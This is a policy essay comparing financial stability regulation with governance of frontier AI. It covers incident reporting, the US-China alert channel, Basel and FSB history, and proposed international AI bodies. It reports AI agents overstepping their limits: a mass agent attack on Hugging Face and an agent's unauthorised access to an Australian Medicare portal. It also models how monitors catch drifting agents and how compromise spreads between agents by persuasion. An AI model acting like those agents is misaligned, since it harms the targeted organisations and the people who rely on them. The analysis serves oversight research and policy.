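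In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that nothing absorbs harm from AI agents the way capital absorbs a bank's losses. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. Capital and the losses it covers are both money, whereas one session of an AI agent might leak passwords, pay the wrong person and break a regulation, and these harms have no common unit. A dollar of capital also offsets a dollar of loss from any source, but human review of an agent's actions cannot replace the ability to undo them. Finally, a later payment can replace lost money, but nothing can make leaked data secret again.

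Emergency loans face the same difficulties. An authority could keep engineers, spare computers and backup copies in reserve. These would be worth having, but they are scarcer than central bank money. A central bank can lend to a hundred banks in one night, while a repair team that needs a day for each hospital would take more than three months to finish a hundred. The central bank would still be useful for the financial damage, since a bank whose payment system has stopped may run short of cash even if it is financially sound.

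### Finding out in time

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it.

| Date | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | 0–2 |
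| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports | 46 |

The nine days are the most worrying figure when compared with INSEAD's target of one day. A government that wanted to order a shutdown on 12 July would not have known whose agents to shut down. Bank supervisors rarely have this problem, because a bank that is losing deposits calls them itself. From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face's disclosure was public but the source was still unknown. A request on 16 July, sent through a shared channel, for every large developer to search its own logs might have shortened the gap, though OpenAI may already have been searching.

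A second case took much longer to reach the government. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Mengesha and colleagues found that few places require reports of AI incidents, and Australia was not among them. A crisis group cannot respond to an event its members have not heard of, so for AI the duty to notify probably matters more at this stage than the power to intervene.

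### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to a crisis group of home and host authorities for AI is a channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of an emergency line to a 2023 summit in California. When the two sides met in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The new Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

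On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Keeping the two subjects apart was sensible, given what had happened in Switzerland. Both governments announced the system within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that Washington's uses the term "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", and Beijing's uses "AI incidents".

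Neither statement defines an incident. The White House gave no starting date and did not specify what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and would continue their wider dialogue in Shenzhen the following week (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

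The experts VOA interviewed disagree about which incidents should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an alert would probably follow if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly qualify under Triolo's standard but might well be excluded under Chan's. A channel that covers only incidents in the two countries would exclude the Medicare case, and even if an alert had been sent, it would have gone to Beijing rather than Canberra.

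Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would need dedicated technical staff. He is surely right that domestic reporting has to come first. Even if the channel had existed in July, Washington could not have told Beijing whose agents were involved until OpenAI knew, nine days after the attack began.

The US-China channel is so far only an agreement to talk, whereas a bank's crisis group covers a named bank and has a written plan and members who have met before. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow. But even a basic hotline could be valuable if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was an accident or an attack.

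### When a response cannot help

Nagaraj and Lee argue that no response, however fast, works for one kind of event. In their monograph, they model groups of agents that can affect one another and share a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build many products.

In the model, an outbreak dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, and can grow through the whole group if it compromises more than one. Cutting network links lowers this number. But a compromised agent may also send messages that persuade others to do something harmful, so Nagaraj and Lee add the spread through persuasion to the spread through shared software. If an agent passes trouble to 0.7 others through shared software and to 0.5 through persuasion, the total is 1.2 and the outbreak can grow, although it would have died out through either route alone. Responders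 who disconnect the software but let the agents keep exchanging messages may therefore fail to contain an outbreak.

Another part concerns speed. Monitors check an agent at regular intervals, and the agent may slip unnoticed into a state in which it drifts towards a safety limit. Intervention is fast enough if:

detection time + reaction time < distance to the limit / speed of drift

In one example, a trading agent is 2 units from its borrowing limit and drifts towards it at 0.1 units a second, so it would reach the limit in 20 seconds. The monitor needs about 35 checks to confirm a problem. With ten checks a second, it detects the problem in about 3.5 seconds and reacts in another 0.05, well before the agent reaches the limit. With one check every 30 seconds, detection takes more than 17 minutes, which is too late to keep the agent within its limit even with full authority to intervene.

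The agent could bring a drifting position back within its limit. It could not take back a payment that nobody can reverse. Nagaraj and Lee assume that irreversible events of this kind arrive at random at a constant rate, which they call Λ. The chance of at least one within a period T is then:

1 − e^(−ΛT)

If the rate is 1 percent a month, the chance over a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3 percent. Extra monitors, faster checks and stronger powers to intervene would not change this, because the formula does not include them. If half of the agent's opportunities to do such damage were removed before it started work, the rate would halve and the chance would fall to 5.8 percent. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only preventive measures built into the system in advance, including less dependence on any single foundation model, can reduce the risk.

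The monograph's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, as it openly states. It assumes that the irreversible event is instantaneous and that the event's rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, not on what the operators do while the agent is running. The simulations agree with the formula, but they use the same assumptions, so they cannot test them. All the numbers are illustrative.

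The assumption that an act has zero duration suits a payment order but not the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Stopping that attack on the first day could presumably have reduced the damage. Nagaraj and Lee accept that intervention can help when an act takes longer than detecting and reacting to it.

The assumption about the rate is harder to defend. Suppose the operators in the example see something odd after six months and disconnect the agent for good. The agent can do no irreversible harm after that, so the chance over the year falls from 11.3 to 5.8 percent, the same as if they had halved the rate at the start. The model excludes this by assuming that operators cannot affect the rate. Its result holds for a disaster that comes without warning from an agent that stays in service, but it does not show that monitoring is useless against irreversible harm in general,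 since many disasters have warning signs.

Even with that limit, the practical advice is good. Trading firms already block oversized orders before they reach the exchange, because they cannot cancel a completed trade. Nagaraj and Lee also recommend settlement delays and confirmation steps, which give somebody time to stop an action before it takes effect. For example, an agent is much easier to supervise if its large payments wait an hour before they are sent.

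Developers could likewise offer a new model only through their own servers for the first six months, and publish the weights if no serious problem had turned up. Researchers found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, while Anthropic could still switch the model off.

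## Coordinating national regulators through an international board

A developer in one country can sell a model in a hundred others, so an authority that tests or suspends models at home only partly protects its citizens. Bank supervisors have a similar problem with global banks and coordinate mainly through the Basel Committee and the FSB, on which Bremmer and Suleyman based their Geotechnology Stability Board.

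### How the FSB works

The FSB has very little formal power. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) creates no legal rights or obligations. The members are 24 countries and territories (including China and Russia), the European Union, international organisations such as the IMF, and standard-setters such as the Basel Committee. A large country typically sends its finance ministry, its central bank and a financial regulator. Members meet in a plenary that takes every decision by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Bigger economies get more seats, but this matters less than it would if members voted.

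Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) promise to implement international financial standards and to let other members review how well they do it. The FSB calls its method "moral suasion and peer pressure". UNSW CLMR's *Financial Stability Board Handbook for Peer Reviews* describes thematic reviews, which examine how all members have applied one standard, and country reviews, which examine a single member. According to UNSW CLMR's *FSB publishes peer review of the United States*, the US review found good progress on the oversight of systemic risk but noted how complex and fragmented the country's regulation is.

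The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a small secretariat, which the Bank for International Settlements houses and helps to fund. National officials and the standard-setters do most of the other work. The standard-setters for banking, insurance and securities markets report to the FSB but stay independent of it. The FSB looks for weaknesses across the financial system and for gaps between the standard-setters' rules. It writes standards itself only on subjects that no standard-setter covers or that concern several of them.

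Peer pressure works better when the peers are powerful. The G20 gives the FSB its mandate, and the FSB reports back on which countries have kept their promises, so a finance minister whose country is late may have to explain the delay to the others. Peer pressure also works better when membership is wide. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) says the FSB's predecessor chose 12 standards as worldwide priorities but struggled to get countries to adopt them, because those whose practices most needed to improve were not members.

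### One rule's path into national law

The output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its risk-weighted assets by using its own models, is a good test of this system. The Basel Committee published it in 2017 as part of the final Basel III package, which was due to take effect in January 2023. No bank has to obey the Committee, so regulators in each country draft their own version, consult on it, publish a final rule and bring it into force. The Committee tracks these stages on a public dashboard, then assesses how closely each national version matches the original and how much any differences matter.

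By September 2025 most FSB members had final rules for the floor, according to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025). Türkiye had only draft rules, and Mexico had no draft. Britain had committed to implementing the floor at the start of 2027. The United States, the most important member without final rules, had no timetable.

American regulators had published a first proposal for the whole package in July 2023, under Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that it would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 20 percent. The banks campaigned against it and persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider. The rule was still unfinished when Donald Trump returned to office. Barr resigned as vice chair in early 2025, saying he wanted to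 avoid a legal fight with the president, and Michelle Bowman took over. In March 2026 she issued proposals that would cut the same requirements by about 4.8 percent.

A bank that needs $100 billion of capital today would have needed about $120 billion under Barr's plan and would need about $95 billion under Bowman's. Yet *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes the 2026 package as a second full attempt to implement the same international agreement. At least in this case, who was running the Federal Reserve's supervision has mattered more than the agreement to how much capital American banks hold.

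The new version is only partly a retreat. It would stop banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk, as RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) notes. A bank without a model cannot game one, so for those risks the ban would address the problem more directly than a floor does. The regulators also expect capital to stay "substantially higher" than before the 2008 crisis, according to Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two* (2026). The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to advance the proposals, with Barr dissenting. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that these and other recent rules together would reduce required Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, by 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank.

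Bowman has told a House committee that she expects to finalise the package shortly, according to Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*. If she does, the final rules will come almost four years after the Basel Committee's deadline.

One country's delay also makes it harder for others to keep their promises. The EU and Britain wrote final rules for market risk, another part of the 2017 package, and then postponed them. The FSB cites the Basel Committee's warning that late countries put unnecessary pressure on those that keep to the timetable. This pressure arises because a bank in London or Frankfurt competes for the same trades as one in New York.

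The FSB's wider record is better than this case suggests. Its members have adopted most of the Basel standards published in 2010, though often late, and their national versions mostly match the originals. The FSB says the 2017 reforms that members have already adopted helped prevent a worse crisis in 2023. But countries have been slower to adopt recent recommendations than those agreed soon after 2008, and in March 2026 the FSB announced that it would look into why. Basel III will probably take nearly 20 years to go from its beginnings to full adoption. At that pace, an AI standard begun in 2020, when GPT-3 was released, would come fully into force around 2040.

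### Is financial regulation above politics?

The history of the output floor contradicts the political half of Eurasia Group's claim that macroprudential governance operates largely above politics and geopolitics. American banks and legislators stopped one version of an agreed rule, and a new administration introduced a much milder one.

The geopolitical part of the argument is better supported. China, Russia and the United States all belong to the FSB, and any one of them can block its decisions, yet it has produced a long list of agreed reforms. Rivalry with China does not appear to have played much part in the American delay. Eurasia Group attributes this cooperation to universal respect for financial stability, but FSB membership also commits a government to very little, which explains the cooperation at least as well. A government can agree to a rule in Basel and change its mind at home,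 and the FSB "fully respects the independence of jurisdictions" in deciding when and how to act.

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a stronger board for AI, with the power to order dangerous models off the internet. Governments may not accept a rival's influence over such orders, even if they tolerate its veto over recommendations. Governments' indifference has protected the FSB, but a board can rely less on that indifference as it gains power.

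International coordination can fail when a major country withdraws, as the effort to set a minimum corporate tax showed. In IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD recalls that countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15 percent, which would have affected the large technology companies. The effort unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States immediately after returning to office. Even the FSB may be losing some of its protection from such political changes. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, discussed challenges to multilateralism in its latest annual report.

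### What AI does not yet have

An IPS Journal article argues that the Basel Committee works because its members are officials with roughly the same job. AI has no equivalent group of officials. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

Mehta suggests building the group from existing bodies. The EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and two American agencies would each collect reports at home, using the same form, and agree to recognise one another's work. He points out that Basel has no global regulator either, but the Basel Committee's members can enforce at home what they agree in the committee. Of the bodies Mehta has in mind, only the AI Office could currently impose an agreed standard, because it has legal powers over developers. Britain's institute relies on developers' cooperation, and neither American agency can make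 a company report an incident.

Regulators would also struggle to write a standard that anyone could check. Reviewers can tell that Mexico has not adopted the Basel III output floor because the standard sets a number, 72.5 percent, and a date. Most international texts on AI are statements of principle. In July 2026, 170 countries met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written by Costa Rica's technology minister, proposes a common safety baseline that would draw on the OECD's principles, a G7 code of conduct, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 and several other documents. Such a baseline would be a useful list of topics, but reviewers could not judge whether a country was late in meeting it until someone added thresholds and deadlines.

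The article's suggestion that a few countries run joint regulatory sandboxes looks more promising. Financial regulators do this when they test new products across borders through the Global Financial Innovation Network. If officials from five countries tested the same model together, they would soon discover where they disagreed on what counted as a pass and would have to argue about figures.

The last missing condition is a shared interest in stability. A global banking crisis hurts almost every country, so each government has reason to want other countries' banks to be safe. Governments also share an interest in preventing AI agents from escaping and criminals from using models to attack hospitals. But a government that hopes to win an AI race may see a rival's caution as an opportunity and suspect that any proposed limit is meant to hold it back.

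Because only a few countries build frontier models, an AI board would find it harder than banking regulators do to work around a missing member. When the United States was late with the output floor, most other members could still apply it to their own banks and get most of the benefit. Without the United States or China, an AI board's rules would apply mostly to companies that do not build the most capable models. But an agreement between those two governments would cover much of the industry, which no two countries could achieve in banking.

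### Who would hold the authority

Governments and companies put forward at least six arrangements in 2026. They differ most in who could say no to a developer.

| Arrangement | Who would hold authority | What it could do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency (June) | An American federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator | Block unsafe models by law | A law to create it |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | A board with a majority of independent experts, funded by the laboratories and backed by Washington | Test models before release, at first by consent | A way to bind Chinese developers |
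| Altman's forum (July) | Governments, under American leadership | Coordinate oversight across countries | Appeal to governments wary of American leadership |
| Finnish-Norwegian institution (September) | UN member states | Set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross thresholds | American and Chinese support |
| US–China dialogue (September) | The two governments | Discuss risks and exchange alerts about incidents | Rules and a permanent staff |
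| White House Accord (September) | The companies, checked by outside auditors | Improve each company's internal controls | Legal force |

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled his proposed body on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight and is funded by them. According to TechCentral, laboratories would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the plan to varying degrees.

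Only the second stage resembles FINRA, because American brokers generally have to belong to FINRA to deal with the public. A voluntary body can test only the models that companies choose to send. Making participation compulsory needs the government's help, but Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

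Dario Amodei of Anthropic would begin with compulsion, through a plan that lets a federal official refuse to allow a model onto the market, much as the aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft. This plan is the clearest about who decides, but it would require Congress to legislate and would apply only to the United States.

By contrast, the White House Accord relies on companies to police themselves. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. All of these are microprudential, since each auditor would look at one company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment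 and perhaps the president's anger.

The dialogue between Washington and Beijing is the only arrangement in which both leading AI powers take part. The governments have not even agreed on its name, which is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in Washington and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in China's statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). It is a series of meetings between officials, and its main practical result so far is the incident channel. It has no standards to implement and gives no say to other countries, including those whose hospitals and banks run on American or Chinese models.

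### The search for a wider agreement

Finland and Norway tried to give those other countries a role. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution". The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, and the call sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

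The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). That agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants under treaties that bind the countries concerned, which makes it a much more demanding model than the FSB. The proposal combines the two models. It calls for verification, as the atomic agency does, but also for setting standards and bringing governments together, which is closer to the FSB's role.

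The sponsors seem willing to accept less. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, personally prefers a UN agency but wants to keep other options open, so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the idea, because he finds those groups more focused. The G20 created the FSB.

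On 9 November, French President Macron announced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) at a remote meeting of governments and companies. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Trend's *Bir neçə ölkə və texnologiya şirkətləri süni intellekt təhlükəsizliyi ilə bağlı bəyannamə*. Trend's list of signatories does not include Google, Meta, xAI or the American and Chinese governments.

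The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and better systems for sharing information and early warnings. Developers would disclose known risks, build in ways to interrupt their models, and contribute non-sensitive results to a public directory (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The directory is the most macroprudential part, because it might let outsiders notice the same weakness in several companies' models. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

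The next opportunity is Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a leading topic and has offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation the same year (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)). A G20 agreement would need the support of both the United States and China, and would probably have to be vague to get it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries could choose different ways of monitoring models.

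### Stopping developers from shopping for lenient rules

Differences between national rules become a problem when companies exploit them by moving business to countries with softer rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. The FSB notes that the rules are often softer because a country has not carried out measures it agreed to. Bremmer and Suleyman expected technology companies to use the same tactic, and wanted their board to stop it.

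Hassabis's plan would partly remedy this by applying the rule according to where a model is sold rather than where its developer is based. A laboratory that moved abroad to avoid American tests would still have to pass them to sell to Americans. This works for services that a company sells openly in a large market, but it does not cover a model that a laboratory uses only in-house, and it cannot do much about one that anyone can download. TechCentral adds that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit models.

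Small countries can't use the remedy alone, since a developer might stay out of a market the size of Estonia's. If the 20 countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian call acted together, they would be much harder to ignore. But if each insisted on its own 30-day review and the reviews ran one after another, a model would wait 600 days. To avoid that delay, the countries would have to accept one another's tests, as Mehta suggests. Developers would then have a reason to take every model to the most lenient tester. A board could reduce that temptation by having members review each other's testing institutes, the way the FSB's members review each other's supervisors. Reviewers could, for instance, give the same model to two institutes and compare the results.

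### Capture by industry and abuse by the state

Companies could bend an authority over frontier models to their own interests, which economists call regulatory capture, or a government could use the authority against companies and countries that displease it.

Banking shows how hard it is to agree on whether capture has happened. The advocacy group Better Markets has sued the Federal Reserve, alleging that Bowman met secretly with the heads of large banks to shape the new capital rules. Perera (2026) reports in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* that the Federal Reserve wants the judge to dismiss the case because the rules are not final. The allegation is unproven, but Asharq Al-Awsat reports that some large banks are pressing Bowman for more relief, including smaller surcharges for global systemically important banks. She told Congress in June that her proposal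 was already a compromise, because the industry's preferred approach would have cut capital to levels that made some people uncomfortable.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, sees the same danger in the AI companies' plans. TechCentral quotes his warning that a process limited to companies "solves the companies' problems" and lets governments appear to be acting. He also argued that the Basel Committee succeeded because breaking its standards carried real penalties. The Committee itself has no power to penalise the United States for missing its deadline, and has not done so. The penalties he describes come from national supervisors, who can punish a bank once a standard has become law. His conclusion about AI still holds, because in most countries no supervisor has that power over an AI laboratory.

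Legal powers do not prevent regulatory capture either. The American aviation regulator, which Amodei uses as a model, could have refused to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

The opposite risk became real in June 2026, when Washington used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. FINRA-style independence is supposed to protect Hassabis's proposed body from that kind of pressure, but the government would still oversee it and keep its export controls. Foreign customers would have even less protection. The South African publication TechCentral points out that no African government would have a say in the body's decisions about which models reached African markets. The FSB's predecessor lost support by excluding the countries it hoped to change, and an AI board could easily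 make the same mistake.

Many remedies for one risk make the other worse.

| Arrangement | Effect on capture by industry | Effect on abuse by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Companies fund the body voluntarily | Worse, because they can threaten to stop paying | Better, because no government controls the budget |
| The government appoints the board | Better, if appointees have no ties to the companies | Worse, because it can appoint loyalists |
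| Companies choose among licensed private regulators | Worse, because they may pick the most lenient | Better, because no single office decides |
| The law fixes a compulsory levy | Better | Better, unless legislators keep changing it |
| The body publishes its criteria and reasons, and courts hear appeals | Better | Better |
| Foreign officials review the body | Better | Better |

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed the licensed regulators that Mehta discusses. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted, license private firms to oversee developers, and then audit those firms. Mehta thinks his central coordinator could collect reports from several of these regulators. The reports would help officials see the whole industry, and might also help them identify a regulator that never reported problems.

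Foreign review is the remedy that only an international board can provide. Reviewers from Canada or Singapore would have less reason than American officials to please an American laboratory or the White House. Under the FSB's consensus rule, however, a government could in principle block a report about itself. Members of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", so the assessed country cannot block them, according to IPS Journal, which suggests the convention's technical body as a model for AI. Under this rule, a board could publish a finding that one member was suspending foreign models for political reasons, or that its testers had been lenient with a local company, even if that member objected. Publication would not force the government to change course, just as it has not made the United States move faster on the output floor. But banks and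 hospitals abroad could use the finding when deciding whose models to depend on.

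## The conditions on which the analogy depends

The case for copying surcharges, stress tests and stability boards from finance is an argument from analogy:

1. Macroprudential tools work in finance because finance has certain features.
2. AI has the same features.
3. So the tools, suitably adapted, would work for AI.

The analogy supports using macroprudential tools only if technology shares the features of finance that those tools rely on. Some popular comparisons have little to do with those features. According to INSEAD Knowledge, banks and AI companies both rely on opaque models that their executives barely understand. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) calls digital regulation a "rerun" of financial regulation because governments are again tightening the rules and then loosening them. Both observations seem fair, but opacity, for example, is not enough to justify a capital buffer. Weather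 forecasters also use models that few people understand, and nobody proposes a buffer for them.

| Feature of finance | What relies on it |
|---|---|
| Trouble spreads through links between firms, or strikes firms with the same holdings | Exposure limits, system-wide stress tests, surcharges for important banks |
| Auditors can check how much capital a bank has | Capital requirements and buffers |
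| Market prices respond to a bank's riskiness | Measures such as SRISK |
| One bank's failure tends to hurt other banks | Banks' interest in one another's safety |
| Nobody designs most of the shocks | Stress scenarios and early-warning indicators |
| The system can survive the failure of one firm | Resolution plans |

If AI lacks one of these features, the analogy does not collapse, but the tools in that row become harder to justify.

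### Systemic, or only large?

INSEAD Knowledge points out that the 2008 crisis was systemic in two senses. Trouble at some banks spread through the financial system, and trouble in one industry then harmed the whole world. AI could do worldwide harm without anything spreading from one AI company to another. Macroprudential tools would then be of little use, because they act on companies' links and common exposures.

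One way to tell whether the links between failures matter is to imagine the same number of failures happening independently and ask whether the total harm would be much smaller. Suppose ten employers use AI to screen job applicants, and each system wrongly rejects 20 percent of good candidates. If the systems err independently, a good candidate has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same model and it judges each candidate the same way every time, the chance is 20 percent. Each employer makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but with a shared model the same people are rejected by all ten.

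Carbon emissions from data centres fail this test, because a tonne of carbon does the same damage whichever company emits it, even if the companies have nothing in common. An engineered pathogen also fails. It spreads, but between people rather than companies, so making AI developers less dependent on one another would not slow it down.

### The dispute over "systemic" in EU law

Two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, regulate "systemic risk" from technology but use the term differently. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Digital Services Act, the older of the two, identifies systemic risk better.

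Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale from a model to the products that companies build on it. Hacker and colleagues accept the condition about spreading but would drop the other two.

Hacker and colleagues object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models because a modest model can do widespread harm if enough institutions depend on it. A model could also stop counting as systemic because a rival had released a better one, although its users and faults had not changed. They look for a looser reading of "specific" but reluctantly conclude that the risk must be markedly greater in the most advanced models than in others. This has odd results for hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence. One study they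 cite found a hallucination rate of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for its successor, GPT-4. Since newer models err less often, it is hard to call the problem specific to them, even if people are more likely to believe what they say.

The market condition is awkward for different reasons. Damage to elections or to people's privacy may be serious without showing up in any market.

The Digital Services Act has neither restriction. It requires very large platforms to assess four groups of risks:

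- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm to public health and to children, and gender-based violence.

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to consider how their recommendation systems amplify such harm, which brings it closer to the financial idea of systemic risk. But the Act never defines "systemic risk", and critics cited by Hacker and colleagues complain that an open list of risks invites political pressure and bargaining with the platforms. Hacker and colleagues also cite scholars who think the AI Act uses "systemic" mainly to express caution about unknown dangers, without identifying a system whose stability is at stake.

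Hacker and colleagues propose four levels at which AI can create systemic risk.

| Level | How harm spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services depend on one model | A biased model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at once |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Trading systems all sell in a panic |
| Model and platform | A platform amplifies what the model produces | The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on X |
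| Model and institution | An institution builds the model into its decisions | Policing software repeats past bias when it decides where to send officers |

The single-model and multi-model levels match what bank supervisors call common exposure, and platform amplification resembles the feedback in a fire sale. The institutional level fits the analogy less well. Biased policing software can harm thousands of people, but the harm stays in one city unless other police forces buy the same software.

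They are right that the AI Act focuses too much on what a model can do and too little on who depends on it. However, their own framework is too broad. They apply it to large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and all three meet its criteria. For the environment, they point to a feedback loop in which a hotter planet makes data centres use more energy for cooling. The loop is real, but no regulator could weaken it by reducing the links between AI companies.

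A law can cover a grave harm without calling it systemic. California's frontier AI law attaches its duties to "catastrophic risk". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that this category has no direct counterpart in the EU regime. California's term is clearer for harms that are large but not systemic, and it does not imply that tools for connected firms would help.

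### Capital, prices and rival firms

Auditors can check a bank's capital partly because its counterparties record the same transactions. If Bank A reports a $10 billion loan to Bank B, Bank B's books should show a $10 billion debt. Mehta concedes that AI capability has no such accounting identity. If a laboratory rates its agent's autonomy at 0.4, nobody else holds a matching record against which to check the figure. Banks' usual methods for checking their own models don't solve this problem. According to an article published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), standard validation techniques cannot be applied to AI models, and the evaluations used instead are technically quite different. Inspectors could measure what goes into a model by counting chips and metering electricity, but that wouldn't show them what the model can do.

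The difference from banking is one of degree. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital left out losses almost as large as the capital itself, but anyone with a list of its bonds and that day's prices could have calculated them.

An AI developer's share price is a poor guide to its danger to others, since its shareholders may not bear the harm. Legislators could partly fix this by making developers pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the shareholders can expect to lose only $500 million a year. Even if investors had perfect information, the share price would reflect at most a tenth of the expected damage.

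Banks also have a selfish reason to care about one another's safety. In 1998, 14 financial firms put about $3.6 billion into Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund, because they feared its collapse would cost them more. If an AI laboratory went bankrupt, its rivals could probably win its customers and hire its engineers, and most of the losses would fall on its investors and suppliers.

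A bank can gain from a rival's failure, as UBS did from the fall of Credit Suisse, and a serious AI accident could hurt every laboratory by frightening customers or provoking strict laws. Still, a laboratory that discovers a flaw in a competitor's model has less reason to help than a bank has to help a competitor it has lent money to. This weakens the case for relying on laboratories to warn each other voluntarily.

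### Accidents and attacks

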